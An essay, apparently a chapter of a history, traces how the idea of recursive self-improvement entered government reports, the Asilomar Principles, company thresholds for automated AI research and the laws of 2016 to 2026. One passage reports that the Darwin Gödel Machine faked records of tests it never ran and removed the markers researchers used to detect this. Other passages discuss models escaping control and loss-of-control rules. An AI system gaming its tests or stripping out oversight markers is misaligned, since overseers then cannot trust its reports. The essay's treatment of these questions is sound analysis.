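The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016) came out on the same day. The committee received 67 written submissions and heard 12 witnesses. It quoted the 2014 article by Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and Wilczek, including their warning that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction might be "our worst mistake ever". It left out their sentence about machines that repeatedly improve their own design.

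The report does use the word "self-improve" in a passage about testing. Robotics researchers had told the committee that autonomous systems are hard to check because they learn, adapt and self-improve while in use. Yudkowsky would have called this only weak self-improvement.

Institutes that studied existential risk were well represented in evidence to the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee. *Oral evidence* (2016) for 24 May lists a joint submission from Bostrom's institute, the Cambridge centre, the Global Priorities Project and the Future of Life Institute. They asked for a commission like the one the philosopher Mary Warnock led on the ethics of IVF in the early 1980s. Owen Cotton-Barratt, from Bostrom's institute, told MPs that Britain was "world-leading" in research on these questions and gave the Oxford and Cambridge institutes as examples.

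The committee used both phrases in its conclusions, describing Britain as world-leading in considering the implications of AI and well placed to provide intellectual leadership. It also recommended a standing commission on AI. That recommendation can't be credited to the institutes alone, because the innovation foundation Nesta had called for a similar body in February. The commission was meant to propose principles for AI in general rather than concentrate on superintelligence, and to advise the government and encourage public discussion.

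The committee thought it "too soon" for rules covering the whole field. The Oxford Martin School (2016), whose researchers had given evidence, summarised the report as a call for transparent, unbiased and accountable AI systems.

### How the European Parliament shortened its warning

In Brussels the process started with a much graver text, the European Parliament's *Draft Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules* (2016), dated 31 May and written by Mady Delvaux, a member from Luxembourg. It began with Frankenstein's monster and the Golem of Prague. One of its recitals (the "whereas" clauses that give reasons for a resolution) warned that AI could surpass human intellect within a few decades. If people were not prepared, that could threaten their ability to control their own creation and perhaps to "ensure the survival of the species". The recital didn't explain how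 AI would become so capable.

Members then tried to soften it. Parltrack's *Activities of Mady DELVAUX related to 2015/2103(INL)* includes an amendment that replaced "within the space of a few decades" with "in a long-term perspective", so Delvaux herself may have proposed the change. Another amendment, which Parltrack dates to October 2016, moved the threat to "some future point" and asked for close monitoring instead of preparation. Both amendments kept the words about control and survival.

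The European Parliament went further than either amendment. Its *Civil law rules on robotics* (2017) keeps only the possibility that "in the long-term, AI could surpass human intellectual capacity". The text no longer gives a reason to act, since being less intelligent than a machine isn't in itself a danger.

Delvaux's draft had also included a request for a European agency to provide expertise on robotics and AI. The European Parliament's summary, *Civil law rules on robotics*, shows that members kept this request. They evidently wanted an agency even without the warning about human survival. The draft contained plenty of other reasons for one, including accidents, lost jobs and uncertainty about who pays when a robot causes harm. According to EUbusiness, the European Commission could refuse to propose a law as long as it explained why.

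### The Asilomar Principles and California

The text that came closest to a rule on self-improvement originated at a conference. In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute invited researchers, executives, economists, lawyers and philosophers to Asilomar, where the AAAI panel had met eight years earlier. The institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes how the organisers collected opinions from existing reports, looked for overlaps to draft a list of principles, and asked the participants for changes before the meeting. At Asilomar, small groups rewrote the principles and sometimes produced competing versions. The organisers then polled all the participants and kept the 23 principles that at least 90 per cent supported.

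Under Principle 22, "Recursive Self-Improvement", AI systems designed to improve or copy themselves in a way that could rapidly increase their quality or quantity "must be subject to strict safety and control measures". This covers von Neumann's self-copying machines as well as Good's self-improving ones. The principle does not specify the measures, who should apply them or how fast "rapidly" is. The words "designed to" also leave a gap, because a company whose engineers use AI to write parts of the next AI could reasonably claim that it has not designed a system to improve itself.

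People could sign the list without believing in an intelligence explosion. Toby Walsh signed it, although he had argued a year earlier that the singularity might never be near, and his comment to the Future of Life Institute was about autonomous weapons. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, agreed with the principle that people should avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of AI, but it bothered him because it seemed to imply that superhuman AI was an immediate danger. He considered that a distraction from unemployment and terrorism. Yampolskiy took the opposite view and compared the principle to the way cryptographers prepare for the worst case.

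In *Getting democracy wrong*, Blue and Hogan (2024) argue that an invitation-only meeting let the people who build AI, and those most concerned about the far future, decide which questions the public would discuss. This is a fair objection to treating 90 per cent support as a broad consensus, because the organisers chose who could vote. Their claim that much of the meeting dealt with ways to circumvent regulation is weaker, because one of the session descriptions they quote is about how to update laws and international treaties to keep pace with AI.

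They also describe what happened after biologists met at Asilomar in 1975. A year later, the US National Institutes of Health turned the biologists' recommendations into guidelines that the laboratories it funded had to follow. No government made principle 22 a condition of research funding. GeekWire said that principle 22 and the principle on superintelligence sounded like the start of a science-fiction plot.

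Musk, who had endorsed the principles, called for binding rules in July 2017. He told a meeting of US state governors in Rhode Island that AI was a fundamental risk to the existence of human civilisation, and that governments should regulate it before something went wrong. Doug Ducey, the governor of Arizona, said he was surprised to hear a call for regulation before anyone knew exactly what they were dealing with. Musk then fell back on a weaker request, answering that government's first job was to learn more about the subject.

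The California Legislature's resolution *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) reproduces the whole list, including the principle on recursive self-improvement, and expresses support for it as "guiding values". According to Plural's *ACR 215* (2018), the resolution had 73 sponsors and passed the Senate on 30 August. Its author, Assemblyman Kevin Kiley, told Techwire that the heads of AI at Facebook, Google and Apple had signed the principles and that Musk and Hawking had endorsed them.

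Yudkowsky's phrase now appeared in an official act of a legislature, alongside the word "must". But that word came from the text of the Asilomar principles, and the legislature had only expressed support for them. The Future of Life Institute's *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) acknowledges that the principles set no enforceable rules. It also quotes Kiley's hope that endorsing them would reinforce California's "competitive edge" in AI. More than six years later, members of the California State Assembly were considering an almost identical resolution.

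### From the House of Lords to Britain's AI strategy

The House of Lords committee on AI published its report, *AI in the UK*, in April 2018. The report described general AI as something that might one day match or surpass people, but concentrated on systems built for particular tasks. The committee proposed a code of five principles, the last being that nobody should give AI the autonomous power to "hurt, destroy or deceive" human beings. This principle could apply to a superintelligence, but it applies equally to a weapon or a fraudulent chatbot. The committee thought general legislation on AI would be inappropriate at that stage.

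In the United States, Congress had created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google. Horvitz, who had set up the 2009 Asilomar panel, was a member. The commission's final report, in March 2021, was mostly about competition with China, but the commissioners also wrote that more general AI could bring sudden leaps in capability and new risks. They advised the government to monitor progress and invest in keeping AI systems in line with human goals and values.

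The British government's National AI Strategy followed in September 2021. Ministers wrote that they took seriously "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence", meaning general AI whose goals conflict with what people want. They gave the Office for AI, a small government unit, the job of coordinating departments' assessments of long-term risks. Five years earlier, the White House had said that such concerns should have little impact on policy.

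| Document | Most specific request about general AI or superintelligence | Step |
|---|---|---|
| National Science and Technology Council, October 2016 | Track milestones | Study or monitoring |
| House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, October 2016 | None | Mention |
| European Parliament, February 2017 | None | Mention |
| House of Lords committee, April 2018 | None | Mention |
| California Legislature, August 2018 | Support for the Asilomar Principles | Mention |
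| US security commission, March 2021 | Monitor progress towards more general AI | Study or monitoring |
| British AI strategy, September 2021 | Assess long-term risks | Study or monitoring |

None of the seven documents imposed a duty, and the requests for monitoring concerned general AI, not self-improving AI. A government could follow all of them without asking any company how much of its AI research was done by AI.

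### What Galanos traced

In *Exploring expanding expertise* (2018), the sociologist Vassilis Galanos studied how the public warnings of 2014 and 2015 got into official reports, using a chronology of public statements and policy documents from 2014 to 2018. The article's main concept is the "expanding expert", a person with real authority in one field who makes claims about another. Galanos follows statements by such people through the press and traces their impact on government documents in the European Union, Britain and the United States. AI experts were largely absent from the debate, and Galanos recommends involving them in policymaking.

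The documents confirm that warnings from famous people reached officials. The Commons committee quoted Hawking, Obama mentioned Musk, and Kiley cited both men to argue for his resolution. The White House report refers to "recent pronouncements from some influential industry leaders".

A chronology can show that the warnings reached officials, but not whether they changed what officials decided or wrote. The Commons committee said it held an inquiry because the government had been unable to produce a short statement of the evidence behind its AI policy. Bundy traced concern about AI partly to fear of the singularity and partly to the recent successes of machine learning in games, self-driving cars and voice assistants. Those successes would probably have led to official reports even without the warnings. Early drafts and interviews with the officials who wrote the reports would be better evidence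 of cause. An early draft of the European recital, for instance, is public, and it shows that the warning was later shortened while the request for an agency was kept.

The absence of experts is also easier to see in the press than in the official inquiries. AI researchers' associations submitted evidence on both sides of the Atlantic, and one of the Commons witnesses, Stephen Muggleton, represented the AAAI. In a later talk, *The Social Construction of AI as Existential Risk*, Galanos describes Hawking and Musk as having little or no knowledge of AI programming. But Russell, a leading AI researcher, co-wrote the passage that the Commons committee attributed to "Hawking and others". Hawking's fame probably explains why people noticed it.

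For the doctoral thesis *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence*, Galanos (2023) interviewed 25 AI specialists in Britain, mainly between 2017 and 2019. Galanos repeats the claim that influential non-specialists shaped government policy, but also concludes that governments had come to treat AI as a narrow technical field with little connection to the old ambition of replicating intelligence. If so, the warnings influenced what officials felt they had to mention much more than how they understood AI.

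### Present harms and the case for rules

Like Weld, the AI group of the Association for Computing Machinery thought that superintelligence distracted people from more immediate dangers. In a response to the White House, which MIRI reproduces, the group complained that the media gave too much space to "celebrity non-experts" and warned that exaggerated ideas of what AI can do might lead people to use it carelessly where it doesn't work.

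The reports themselves show little sign of such a distraction. Only three of the 23 recommendations Bundy counts in the White House report are about tracking milestones. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's chapter on ethics and law discussed testing, transparency, bias, privacy, liability and weapons. One of its examples was a Google photo app that had labelled pictures of black people as gorillas. The warnings may still have taken newspaper space or researchers' time away from such problems, but government documents are poor evidence of whether they did.

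Others thought that attention to either kind of concern could help address the other. Baum (2016) argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that people don't have to choose between near and distant dangers, because some actions address both. The warnings might then have made regulation of any kind more likely, by persuading officials to hold inquiries that went on to deal with ordinary problems. The British evidence partly fits this, since institutes that worried about human extinction had asked for a commission with a much wider remit.

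The binding rules of the time, though, were justified without any theory of superintelligence. Aviation regulators wrote the drone rule because people wanted to fly drones for work. Europe's new data protection law grew out of concern about privacy, and the Commons committee expected it to let people ask for an explanation of an automated decision.

If the warnings made regulation easier, the effect was slow, and Britain is the most likely place to find it. In 2016 a parliamentary committee quoted Hawking and decided it was too soon for general rules. By 2021 ministers were calling the long-term risk serious and had given a government office some responsibility for it. But in 2020 OpenAI had released GPT-3, a language model that could attempt many tasks nobody had specifically trained it to do. Ministers then had new evidence from the technology as well as seven years of warnings from famous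 people.

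## From self-rewriting programs to automated AI research, 2022 to 2025

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the most capable AI systems were very different from Yudkowsky's seed AI, which was meant to read and rewrite its own code. The language model behind ChatGPT consists mainly of billions of numbers, called weights, which computers adjust repeatedly until the model predicts text well. No programmer wrote these weights, and nobody can read through them to find an inefficient routine and fix it.

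But language models can write ordinary computer code, which makes up much of an AI researcher's work. A researcher thinks of a better training method, writes and runs a program to test it on a small model, interprets the result and, if the method works, uses it to train the next large model. AI systems could take over these tasks one by one. Each model would then help its makers build its successor, and the self-improving system would be a company's whole research process.

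*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) called the fully automated form an "intelligence recursion". In it, a population of AI systems designs the next generation without human help, whereas older accounts had a single AI editing itself. If a company had an AI that did world-class research at 100 times human pace, and ran 10,000 copies of it, it would have the equivalent of a million researchers. Even if AI development as a whole became only ten times faster, a decade of it would fit into a year. The paper kept the term "intelligence explosion" for what might follow if the rounds came fast enough and didn't soon level off.

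| Question | Seed AI | Automated AI research |
|---|---|---|
| What improves | One program's own code | The methods, data and software that produce the next model |
| Who directs the work | Programmers at first, then the program | People who set goals and share out computers, while AI systems do more and more of the rest |
| How fast it goes | Long stalls and sudden leaps | Some multiple of the usual pace, limited mainly by computing power |
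| What happens to people | Depends on the first program's goals | Researchers become managers of AI workers; forecasts differ on what follows |

The new version combined ideas from both sides of the 2008 debate. Hanson had argued that progress comes from a large community and thousands of small insights, which describes a company with many AI workers better than a lone program. Yudkowsky had expected gains to lead very quickly to further gains, and a company can copy its best automated researcher in minutes.

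Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* considers a case in which AI systems find better training methods and network designs, and so get far more out of existing chips. Such improvement could be especially fast because nobody would have to build a factory first.

People also used "automation" for much less than this. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, held an expert workshop in July 2025. The workshop's report, *When AI Builds AI*, applies the term to any use of AI that speeds up AI research, which would include a tool that completes a programmer's lines of code. Some observers took the growing use of such tools as a sign that full automation was coming, while others saw it as an ordinary extension of existing software.

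### Letters, a hearing and a plan

The most famous warnings of 2023 did not explain how AI would become capable enough to be dangerous, so people could sign them without a view on that question, as they could with the open letter of January 2015. In a March open letter, the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems and asked whether people should develop "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". In May the Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks directs, released a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated its words to the European Parliament that September (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026).

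*Creating certainty where there is none* (Garibay-Petersen, Lorimer and Menzat, 2025) examined 31 texts by technology commentators, mostly from the year after ChatGPT's release. It found that such texts often present AI as an actor and hide the people who develop it. The pause letter's phrase about minds that "replace us" fits this pattern. The sample can't show how common the pattern was, because the researchers chose prominent texts. Still, the people are harder to overlook when the subject is automated research, because a company has to decide to hand its research over to AI.

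Altman testified to a US Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023. Senator Richard Blumenthal read out Altman's 2015 warning about superhuman machine intelligence, then suggested that he might have had jobs in mind, and Altman answered the question about jobs. Altman also asked for a licensing agency and gave the example of a safety test for whether a model could copy itself and escape. He did not repeat his 2015 proposal that a person approve each round of self-improvement.

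Two months later, Sutskever and his colleague Jan Leike announced a plan for OpenAI to build a roughly human-level AI researcher to work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. OpenAI would then run this researcher on a vast scale to align superintelligence. They promised the project a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured so far and gave themselves four years. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, after both men had left.

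A system that can do alignment research can probably do other AI research too, so the system in this safety plan could speed up the process it was supposed to make safe. The plan also needs people to check each generation before they trust it with the next. Hendrycks and his co-authors later raised the same difficulty, writing that controlling a recursion starts with controlling its first step and that the safeguards on existing models were not very reliable.

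AI researchers outside the companies were divided. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?*, cites a 2023 survey by AI Impacts in which 53 per cent of respondents thought an intelligence explosion at least 50 per cent likely. The actual threshold was slightly lower, because the "about even" answer began at 41 per cent. AI Impacts described the explosion as automated research, a feedback loop in which AI does most research and development and technology advances more than ten times faster within five years.

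### A hundred million researchers

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on Sutskever and Leike's team until OpenAI fired him in April 2024. He says he had asked outside experts to comment on a safety document and OpenAI considered this a leak, according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*. On 4 June he published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page series of essays. He launched an investment fund for AGI at the same time, so he stood to gain if investors believed him, which is a good reason to check his numbers.

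In *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, the chapter on the intelligence explosion, Aschenbrenner starts from the trend that better algorithms had been making AI about three times as efficient every year, or 100,000 times in a decade. A leading laboratory had a few hundred researchers when he wrote. He expected that by 2027 the leading companies would have enough chips to run the equivalent of 100 million human researchers, soon at ten or more times human speed. He concluded that this workforce could make a decade's worth of algorithmic progress in a year or less, which he described as "recursive self-improvement, but no sci-fi required".

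He called it conservative to assume that a million times more research effort would make progress ten times faster. This assumes less than it seems to. If the speed of progress rises with effort raised to some power *a*, then *a* has to be 1/6 to match his figures, and doubling the workforce would make progress only 12 per cent faster.

But *a* may fall towards zero when researchers have to share a fixed number of computers. Most AI research needs experiments, so even a million extra researchers would help little if they had to wait for computers to run them. Aschenbrenner considered this the most important bottleneck, but argued that automated researchers would choose experiments better, run more of them on small models and make fewer mistakes. Colleagues at AI laboratories had told him that avoiding bugs and running only the most useful experiments could cut the computing power needed for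 most projects by a factor of three to ten.

Aschenbrenner's friend James Bradbury asked why, if extra researchers matter so much, the tens of thousands of academics in machine learning don't contribute more to progress at the leading companies. Aschenbrenner thought this was perhaps the most compelling form of the objection. Academics may contribute less because they have far fewer chips than companies do. If so, chips are scarcer than researchers, which counts against his tenfold estimate.

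Work that machines can't do is another limit. If AI systems did 70 per cent of the research instantly and people did the remaining 30 per cent at their old pace, research would go about 3.3 times as fast. A tenfold speed-up would require automating at least 90 per cent of the work. Aschenbrenner accepted this reasoning but guessed that the last tasks would delay progress by only a couple of years.

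He also conceded that the process could not sustain itself indefinitely. A sudden supply of AI workers might make research ten times faster without making each improvement easier to find than the last. That would be an enormous one-off gain, but not the runaway process Good described. Aschenbrenner opened the chapter with Good's paragraph, again without the condition that the machine be docile.

Within three weeks of the essays' publication, Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) summarised them for a general audience, including the prediction that superintelligence would be America's "most important national defense project". Kannegieter (2024), writing for the national security site Lawfare, objected that the case for imminent AGI rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. In September the economist Erik Brynjolfsson interviewed Aschenbrenner at a Stanford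 seminar (Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Situational Awareness* (2024)).

Aschenbrenner presented the development of self-improving AI as a contest between states. In November 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Official American reports on AI had focused mainly on competition with China since at least 2021, so the commission might have recommended this without his essays, although the timing is consistent with their influence.

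*Superintelligence Strategy* was partly an argument against such a project. Schmidt, one of its authors, had chaired the security commission that in 2021 asked the government to monitor progress. The paper argued that if one state began an intelligence recursion, its rivals would have to fear either that it would lose control of the AI or that it would succeed and dominate them. Schmidt and his co-authors expected rivals to respond with sabotage, from cyberattacks to strikes on data centres, and hoped the threat would deter everyone. This deterrent works only if a rival can tell that a recursion has begun. From outside, a data centre running AI researchers may look much like one that answers customers' questions. The paper recommended more openness about what data centres do.

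### A scenario with dates

In April 2025, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) turned the argument into a month-by-month story about an invented company, OpenBrain. Daniel Kokotajlo had worked at OpenAI. In the story, OpenBrain uses each of its models to speed up work on the next, and the speedup is given as a multiplier. A multiplier of 3 means that the company makes as much algorithmic progress in one week as it would have made in three weeks without AI.

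| Date in the story | Multiplier | What the company's researchers do |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | 1.5 | Manage AI assistants closely |
| January 2027 | 3 | Each run a team of AI systems |
| March 2027 | 4 | Choose what to study, while AI systems write the code |
| June 2027 | 10 | Give general direction; without them research would slow by half |
| September 2027 | 50 | Barely keep up |

This multiplier comes close to measuring Yudkowsky's loop, which nobody could have measured in 2008. It also accounts for bottlenecks. In the scenario, the company has a workforce equal to 50,000 of the best human programmers in March 2027, each sped up thirtyfold, yet progress is only four times as fast because experiments still take time. By June algorithms improve ten times as fast, but the supply of chips grows at its usual rate. The scenario attributes about half of AI progress to algorithms and half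 to chips, so overall progress is only about five times as fast.

They also expected the gains to run out. If ordinary research would reach its limits in five to ten years, AI systems working a hundred times faster would reach the same limits in 18 to 37 days. In this scenario, superintelligence arrives because years of ordinary progress happen in weeks.

*AI 2027* was named for the year its authors considered the single most likely for AGI, though they did not think AGI more likely than not by then. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion slipped from 2027 to 2028 while they were writing. In July 2025 the team made its median for a superhuman programmer a year and a half later. They had always said that the events of 2027 might happen up to five times more slowly or more quickly.

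According to the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez, over a million people read the scenario in its first few weeks, including Vice President JD Vance. Vance's reading shows that the idea reached the White House, but not that it changed any decision there. The *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat interviewed Kokotajlo in May and asked in his introduction, "When will Skynet be fully operational?" (Douthat (2025), *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*). Journalists still introduced the subject with the *Terminator* films, even when the guest had numerical estimates of how much AI would speed up research.

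### "The takeoff has started"

On 10 June 2025 Altman wrote in *The Gentle Singularity*, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." He said that existing tools would help people find new scientific insights and build better AI systems. He called this "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", while acknowledging that it was not the same as an AI rewriting its own code entirely by itself.

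Altman's post uses nearly all the old vocabulary, but with milder meanings. Bostrom used "takeoff" for what happens after AI reaches human level, while Altman wrote that it had begun before then. Vinge had thought nobody could see past the singularity, but Altman described the 2030s at some length and wrote that the singularity happens "bit by bit". By these definitions, almost any steady progress in AI would count as a takeoff or a singularity.

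In *Past the event horizon?*, Kahn (2025) explained to *Fortune*'s readers that Altman was not describing fully automated self-improvement and seemed to expect a fairly slow takeoff. The caption above the article was less careful, crediting Altman with saying that humanity had passed the point at which "AI begins to improve itself".

As evidence, Altman cited scientists who said AI had made them two or three times more productive. Such impressions can be badly wrong. In July 2025 METR, a group that tests AI systems, reported a trial in which experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer on tasks when allowed to use early-2025 AI tools, though they believed the tools had saved them time. Even if scientists really had become three times as productive, that speedup might happen only once.

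Some researchers were working on something closer to Yudkowsky's original idea. Kahn describes the Darwin Gödel Machine, built by the AI researcher Jeff Clune and a team at the Tokyo company Sakana AI. The program uses a language model to write software. After a test, it reads the record of its performance, proposes one change to its own code, makes it and takes the test again. An archive keeps every working version, including the weaker ones, so that later changes can start from any of them. After 80 generations, its score on a common programming test rose from 20 to 50 per cent.

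Schmidhuber's Gödel machine had to prove that a change was an improvement, but this program only had to pass a test, which it could do by cheating. It sometimes produced fake records of tests it had never run. When the researchers rewarded it for doing this less, it sometimes removed the markers they used to detect the fake records. The program improved the tools around its language model but never changed the model itself, and the researchers chose the test.

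In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) argued that nothing Good described had happened. In November he wrote that no system had ever shown "sustained, open-ended, autonomous self-improvement". Attempts had produced modest gains that levelled off after a cycle or two, he argued, and humans had conceived every major advance of the previous three years. He thought that talk of superintelligence distracted the public from the power of a few technology companies.

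El Louadi was right about open-ended autonomy. The following year, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* said of full autonomy, "We are not there yet", even though the company had reason to say otherwise. But El Louadi overstated how quickly such experiments stall, since the Darwin Gödel Machine kept finding improvements over 80 generations. In another argument, he compared rising research spending with shrinking yearly gains on a test called MMLU, from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. Scores can't go above 100 per cent, so gains had to shrink as models approached the top.

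His evidence also does little to contradict the forecasts. *AI 2027* describes people still doing essential work until well into 2027, so a lack of autonomous self-improvement in 2025 is consistent with its forecast. A better test would have been whether AI assistance was already speeding up research, and by how much.

### The idea becomes a company threshold

By 2025 three leading companies had written down how much automation of AI research would lead them to add safeguards. OpenAI introduced its framework in late 2023, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. The framework at first grouped self-improvement with a model's ability to survive and copy itself, under "model autonomy". OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April, made self-improvement a separate category because a rapid rise in capabilities might be hard to track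 and its harms hard to reverse.

In May 2024, Google DeepMind set thresholds for AI systems' ability to advance AI research. Its example for the lower threshold was a threefold increase in the pace of algorithmic progress. In February 2025, it replaced this with a substantial acceleration over historical rates, which is harder to check.

Anthropic published its first policy in September 2023. From October 2024 the policy had a single threshold, which a model would cross if it could either do all the work of an entry-level researcher or dramatically speed up progress. Anthropic split this into two thresholds on 31 March 2025, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), in force from 14 May, kept them separate.

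| Company and date | Lower level | Higher level | Response at the higher level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Speeds up AI development substantially | Can replace any Google team working on better AI, at similar cost | Stronger protection against theft |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | Can do all the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher | Speeds up progress dramatically | Protection against theft by states, and probably a written case that the risks from misaligned goals are acceptable |
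| OpenAI, April 2025 | As useful as giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Full automation of AI research | No further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |

The higher levels differ more than they appear to. Anthropic defines dramatic acceleration as roughly two years of progress, at the average rate of 2018 to 2024, in a single year. OpenAI gives two signs of full automation. One is an AI research scientist better than any person. The other is an improvement as large as a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months.

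OpenBrain would meet these rules months apart. In January 2027 its algorithms improve three times as fast as normal while its supply of chips grows at the normal rate, so overall progress is about twice as fast. That would meet Anthropic's definition. OpenBrain would not meet OpenAI's speed test until June at the earliest, when overall progress is about five times as fast. If OpenAI then waited three months to be sure, those three months would bring as much progress as fifteen months at the normal rate.

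Most of the required safeguards protect a model from theft. Somebody who stole an automated researcher could start the same process elsewhere, but security doesn't slow the process inside the company that owns the model. At the lower level, OpenAI's table lists only security controls, though another part of the framework mentions a possible report on misalignment for models that can also act alone for long periods. Anthropic requires, or expects to require, a written case about misaligned goals at both levels. In September 2025, Google DeepMind also began to require safety reviews before it used such models widely inside the company.

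OpenAI's halt is the strictest response, but the same update loosened the company's rules on releasing models. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI might release a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. It had previously said it would release nothing above "medium risk". Some safety experts praised OpenAI for publishing the update, and others criticised the change. Vinge had predicted in 1993 that competition would defeat rules of this kind.

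The frameworks also changed what "recursive self-improvement" meant. OpenAI defines it as "fully automated AI R&D", but a company could automate all its research and still find each improvement harder than the last, which is the opposite of what Yudkowsky meant. OpenAI's version works better as a threshold because it is much easier to test for, but crossing it would not show that an intelligence explosion had begun.

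None of these thresholds stopped anything in the first months after they were introduced. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, the first models the company assessed under its new rules, did not reach even the lower level. Anthropic checked for an earlier warning sign, which was whether a model could do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. If it couldn't, the company would assume the model was below both thresholds.

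### Laws and declarations

Between 2016 and 2021, official texts only mentioned superintelligence or asked somebody to study it. Governments then went further, and several put duties on companies, although most of these duties concerned loss of control in general rather than self-improvement specifically. The step listed in the table for each text is the strongest thing it does about loss of control or self-improvement.

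| Text | Self-improvement | Step |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order, October 2023 | Not named; covers models that evade human control | Requirement, revoked in January 2025 |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Not named; covers problems of control | Study or monitoring |
| California's SB 1047, vetoed in September 2024 | Not named; covers models used to create other models | Requirement that never took effect |
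| New York's RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | Not named; covers models used to create other models | Requirement |
| EU code of practice, July 2025 | Named | Requirement for companies that sign |
| California's SB 53, September 2025 | Not named; covers models that evade their developer's control | Requirement |

President Biden's executive order made companies tell the government about very large training runs and share the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. At Bletchley Park, where Good and Turing had worked during the war, 28 countries and the European Union agreed that AI might cause catastrophic harm, partly through unintended problems in controlling it. They promised to cooperate on research but took on no binding obligations.

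California's 2024 bill, SB 1047, came closer to Good's argument. Among other things, it would have required developers to explain how their tests dealt with the possibility that someone might use a model to create another dangerous one. Hendrycks's centre helped draft the bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed on 29 September 2024. (Bareis and colleagues date the veto to August, and Kahn to October.) Bareis and colleagues report that critics complained such bills steered American policy towards speculative threats and away from present harms.

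New York's legislature included similar language in the RAISE Act, which it passed in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, after legislators agreed to amend it to resemble California's new law.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is the only one of the six texts that names self-improvement. It lists loss of control as one of four risks that companies must always assess for their most capable models, and gives self-improvement and the autonomous creation of AI models as possible sources of that risk. Signing is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act requires all makers of such models to assess and reduce serious risks, and following the code is one way to show that they have. Yoshua Bengio, who had signed both open letters of 2023, chaired one of the groups that wrote the code. His role clearly links the warnings to regulation, though it doesn't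 show who proposed the wording.

California's second law, SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, may matter more for automated research than its wording suggests. Large developers must send the state summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, which would include models that automate research. They must also publish a safety framework and follow it, or face fines of up to $1 million. From January 2026, a company whose framework sets a threshold for automated AI research is therefore legally required to respect that threshold, but it can change the threshold if it publishes the change and explains why.

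## Company plans, investors' money and government action in 2026

When the leading companies set thresholds for automated AI research, outsiders had few figures on how much AI was already speeding up that research. In June 2026 Anthropic published some figures in *When AI builds itself*, subtitled "Our progress toward recursive self-improvement, and its implications". Yudkowsky had used the term "recursive self-improvement" twenty-five years earlier in a notice about his institute's tax status.

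Anthropic reported that by May its model Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code added to the company's codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. A typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic called the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because it is based on lines of code and ignores their quality. In a March poll of 130 people from the company's research teams, the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with its Mythos Preview model as they would have without AI. Anthropic thought this was somewhat too high as well.

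Outsiders drew different conclusions. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that if the new lines of code were as good as the old ones, the code figure implied that coding tools had more than doubled each researcher's output. Others at METR disagreed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls a fourfold gain very unlikely, taking it to mean that AI help is worth as much as having every employee do four hours of work in each hour. METR (2026) had already complained in May that Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because of the sample size and framing of a staff survey.

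### What Claude still could not do

Some of Anthropic's other evidence comes closer to research. The company asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. But people had chosen the goal and the scoring method in advance, and the size of the gain depends on how inefficient the original code was.

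Anthropic also tested whether Claude could choose a good next step. It collected 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a detour, showed various models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged the answers. It preferred the suggestion of the best November 2025 model to the researcher's choice 51 per cent of the time, and that of Mythos Preview, in April 2026, 64 per cent of the time. However, the researcher had chosen badly in all of these cases. In another 127 cases, where the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time. The rise from 51 to 64 per cent is therefore evidence that the models improved, but not that Claude had better judgement than the staff.

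Anthropic said that AI systems still lacked judgement. People chose which problems mattered, which results to trust and when to abandon an approach. The company thought judgement might be another skill that AI systems would eventually acquire. It described three possible futures, in which progress stalls, AI systems do most of the work while people direct it, or AI systems build their successors alone. It thought the second was most likely, and expected the slowest remaining step to set the pace. Code review had already become such a step, because Claude wrote code faster than people could check it. Thorstad had used bottlenecks of this kind as an argument against an intelligence explosion.

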